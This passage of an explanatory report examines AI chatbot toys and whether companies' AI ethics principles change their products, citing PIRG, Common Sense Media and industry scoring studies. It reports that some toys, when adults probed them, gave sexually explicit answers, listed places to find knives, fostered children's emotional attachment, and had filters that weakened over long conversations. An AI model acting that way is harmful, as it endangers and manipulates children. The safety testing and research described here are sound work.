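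This is one of the clearest cases of an AI toy changing after somebody found a fault. OpenAI had promised the White House that it would protect children, and it had the highest score of the 16 companies, but its technology still ended up in a toy bear that gave unsuitable responses. The bear improved after outsiders talked to it and published what it said. OpenAI could then act quickly because FoloToy had agreed to its terms.

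Contract terms protect children only if the supplier enforces them. PIRG reported in March 2026 that more than 20 toys ran on OpenAI's models, according to Gadget Review's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Google's terms prohibited using its Gemini models in products for under-18s, but some toys used them. PIRG's researchers set up imitation teddy-bear chatbots on three major platforms, each in less than 15 minutes with hardly any vetting.

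*AI Toys* (2026), by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, was just as critical. It tested Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 using accounts set to ages 6 to 13 and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable", partly because the toys had features that encourage emotional attachment. A safety filter that blocks talk of sex and knives would not address those features, and a maker might well regard attachment as a selling point.

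Among the toy makers, Curio gave the clearest answer on whether it had followed any outside rules. In Education Week's *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'* (2026), Curio said it had worked with an organisation that takes part in a federal programme to ensure its toy followed best practices for children's online safety. This may protect children's data, but it is different from following an AI ethics standard, and the toy's behaviour still worried the testers. The makers of Bondu and Miko 3 did not reply to Education Week.

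PIRG's next report, in November 2026, covered seven chatbot toys. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The $120 panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, as Kumma's had a year earlier. PIRG had already tested the bunny in December 2025, and the bad publicity had evidently not been enough to get it fixed.

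Amazon, Walmart and Macy's moved to withdraw two of the tested toys, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026). The same blog reports that California will pause sales of chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January. In Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026), consumer advocates urge other states to ban such toys.

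These tests show what a toy can say, but not how often a child would hear it, because the testers were adults who deliberately raised risky subjects with a few products from a large market. Still, if a toy will tell a child where to find knives, one documented case is enough to justify fixing it. Makers also have a choice in how their toys respond, since the toys differed and Kumma improved within weeks.

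### Is it ethics washing?

Critics call it "ethics washing" when companies publish principles to look responsible or put off regulation, but carry on as before. The suspicion is older than AI. McNamara and colleagues cite Wood and Rimmer, who argue that codes of ethics became popular because they let organisations appear ethical, but can also be a useful place to start.

The gap between the 77 companies with principles and the 24 that meet expectations on AI governance is consistent with the charge. So are some of the claims that Wang and colleagues rejected. In two of them, Meta and Salesforce decided for themselves what their promises meant and then said they had kept them. Meta argued that publishing documents anyone could read fulfilled its promise to share information with other companies and governments. Salesforce pointed to its rewards for people who report security flaws, without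 specifying that they covered its AI.

Some companies also appear to build principles into their internal reviews. The German software company SAP puts every AI project through a mandatory ethics assessment and has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance. Its policy also covers models it gets from other companies, so it affects purchasing. SAP prohibits some uses outright and turns down projects that do not meet its standards. The alliance does not report how many projects SAP has turned down or altered, which would be the most useful number for judging how much the reviews change what SAP does.

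Wang and colleagues found that Google and Inflection, an AI start-up, included safety assessments in their pre-release process for models. Only these two of the 16 companies earned the point for giving their safety teams real authority or resources. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says companies that filed Hiroshima reports told the organisers that the work had brought internal benefits, but those companies had volunteered for the scheme and were judging their own efforts.

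Even an insincere promise can have value, because outsiders can hold the company to it. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's 2024 study of an older index that scores technology companies on users' rights. Using internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, Kogen found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use. Similarly, since 2024 the investors' coalition has asked companies that publish principles to show how they apply them.

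The charge of ethics washing is partly about motives, which outsiders can rarely prove. The evidence better supports the narrower criticism that a buyer can learn very little about a company's products from its published principles. SAP's reviews suggest that such principles are not always empty.

None of these studies compares the products of companies that adopted principles or standards with those of similar companies that did not. All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored had signed the commitments. The first group to sign averaged 69% and the second 45%, but the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. McNamara and colleagues had a comparison group, but they studied questionnaire answers. PIRG tested products but did not sort their makers by the principles they endorse.

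Toys would suit such a comparison because they are cheap and easy to talk to. Researchers could choose makers with and without an AI ethics standard, match their toys by price and language model, and hold the same few hundred conversations with each toy. The people judging the replies should not know who made each toy. Testing the same toys before and after a company adopted a standard would be even better, because careful companies may be more likely to adopt one. Matching the language models would matter most, since many toys run on models from the same few suppliers, and an update by one supplier could change the results for every toy that uses its model.
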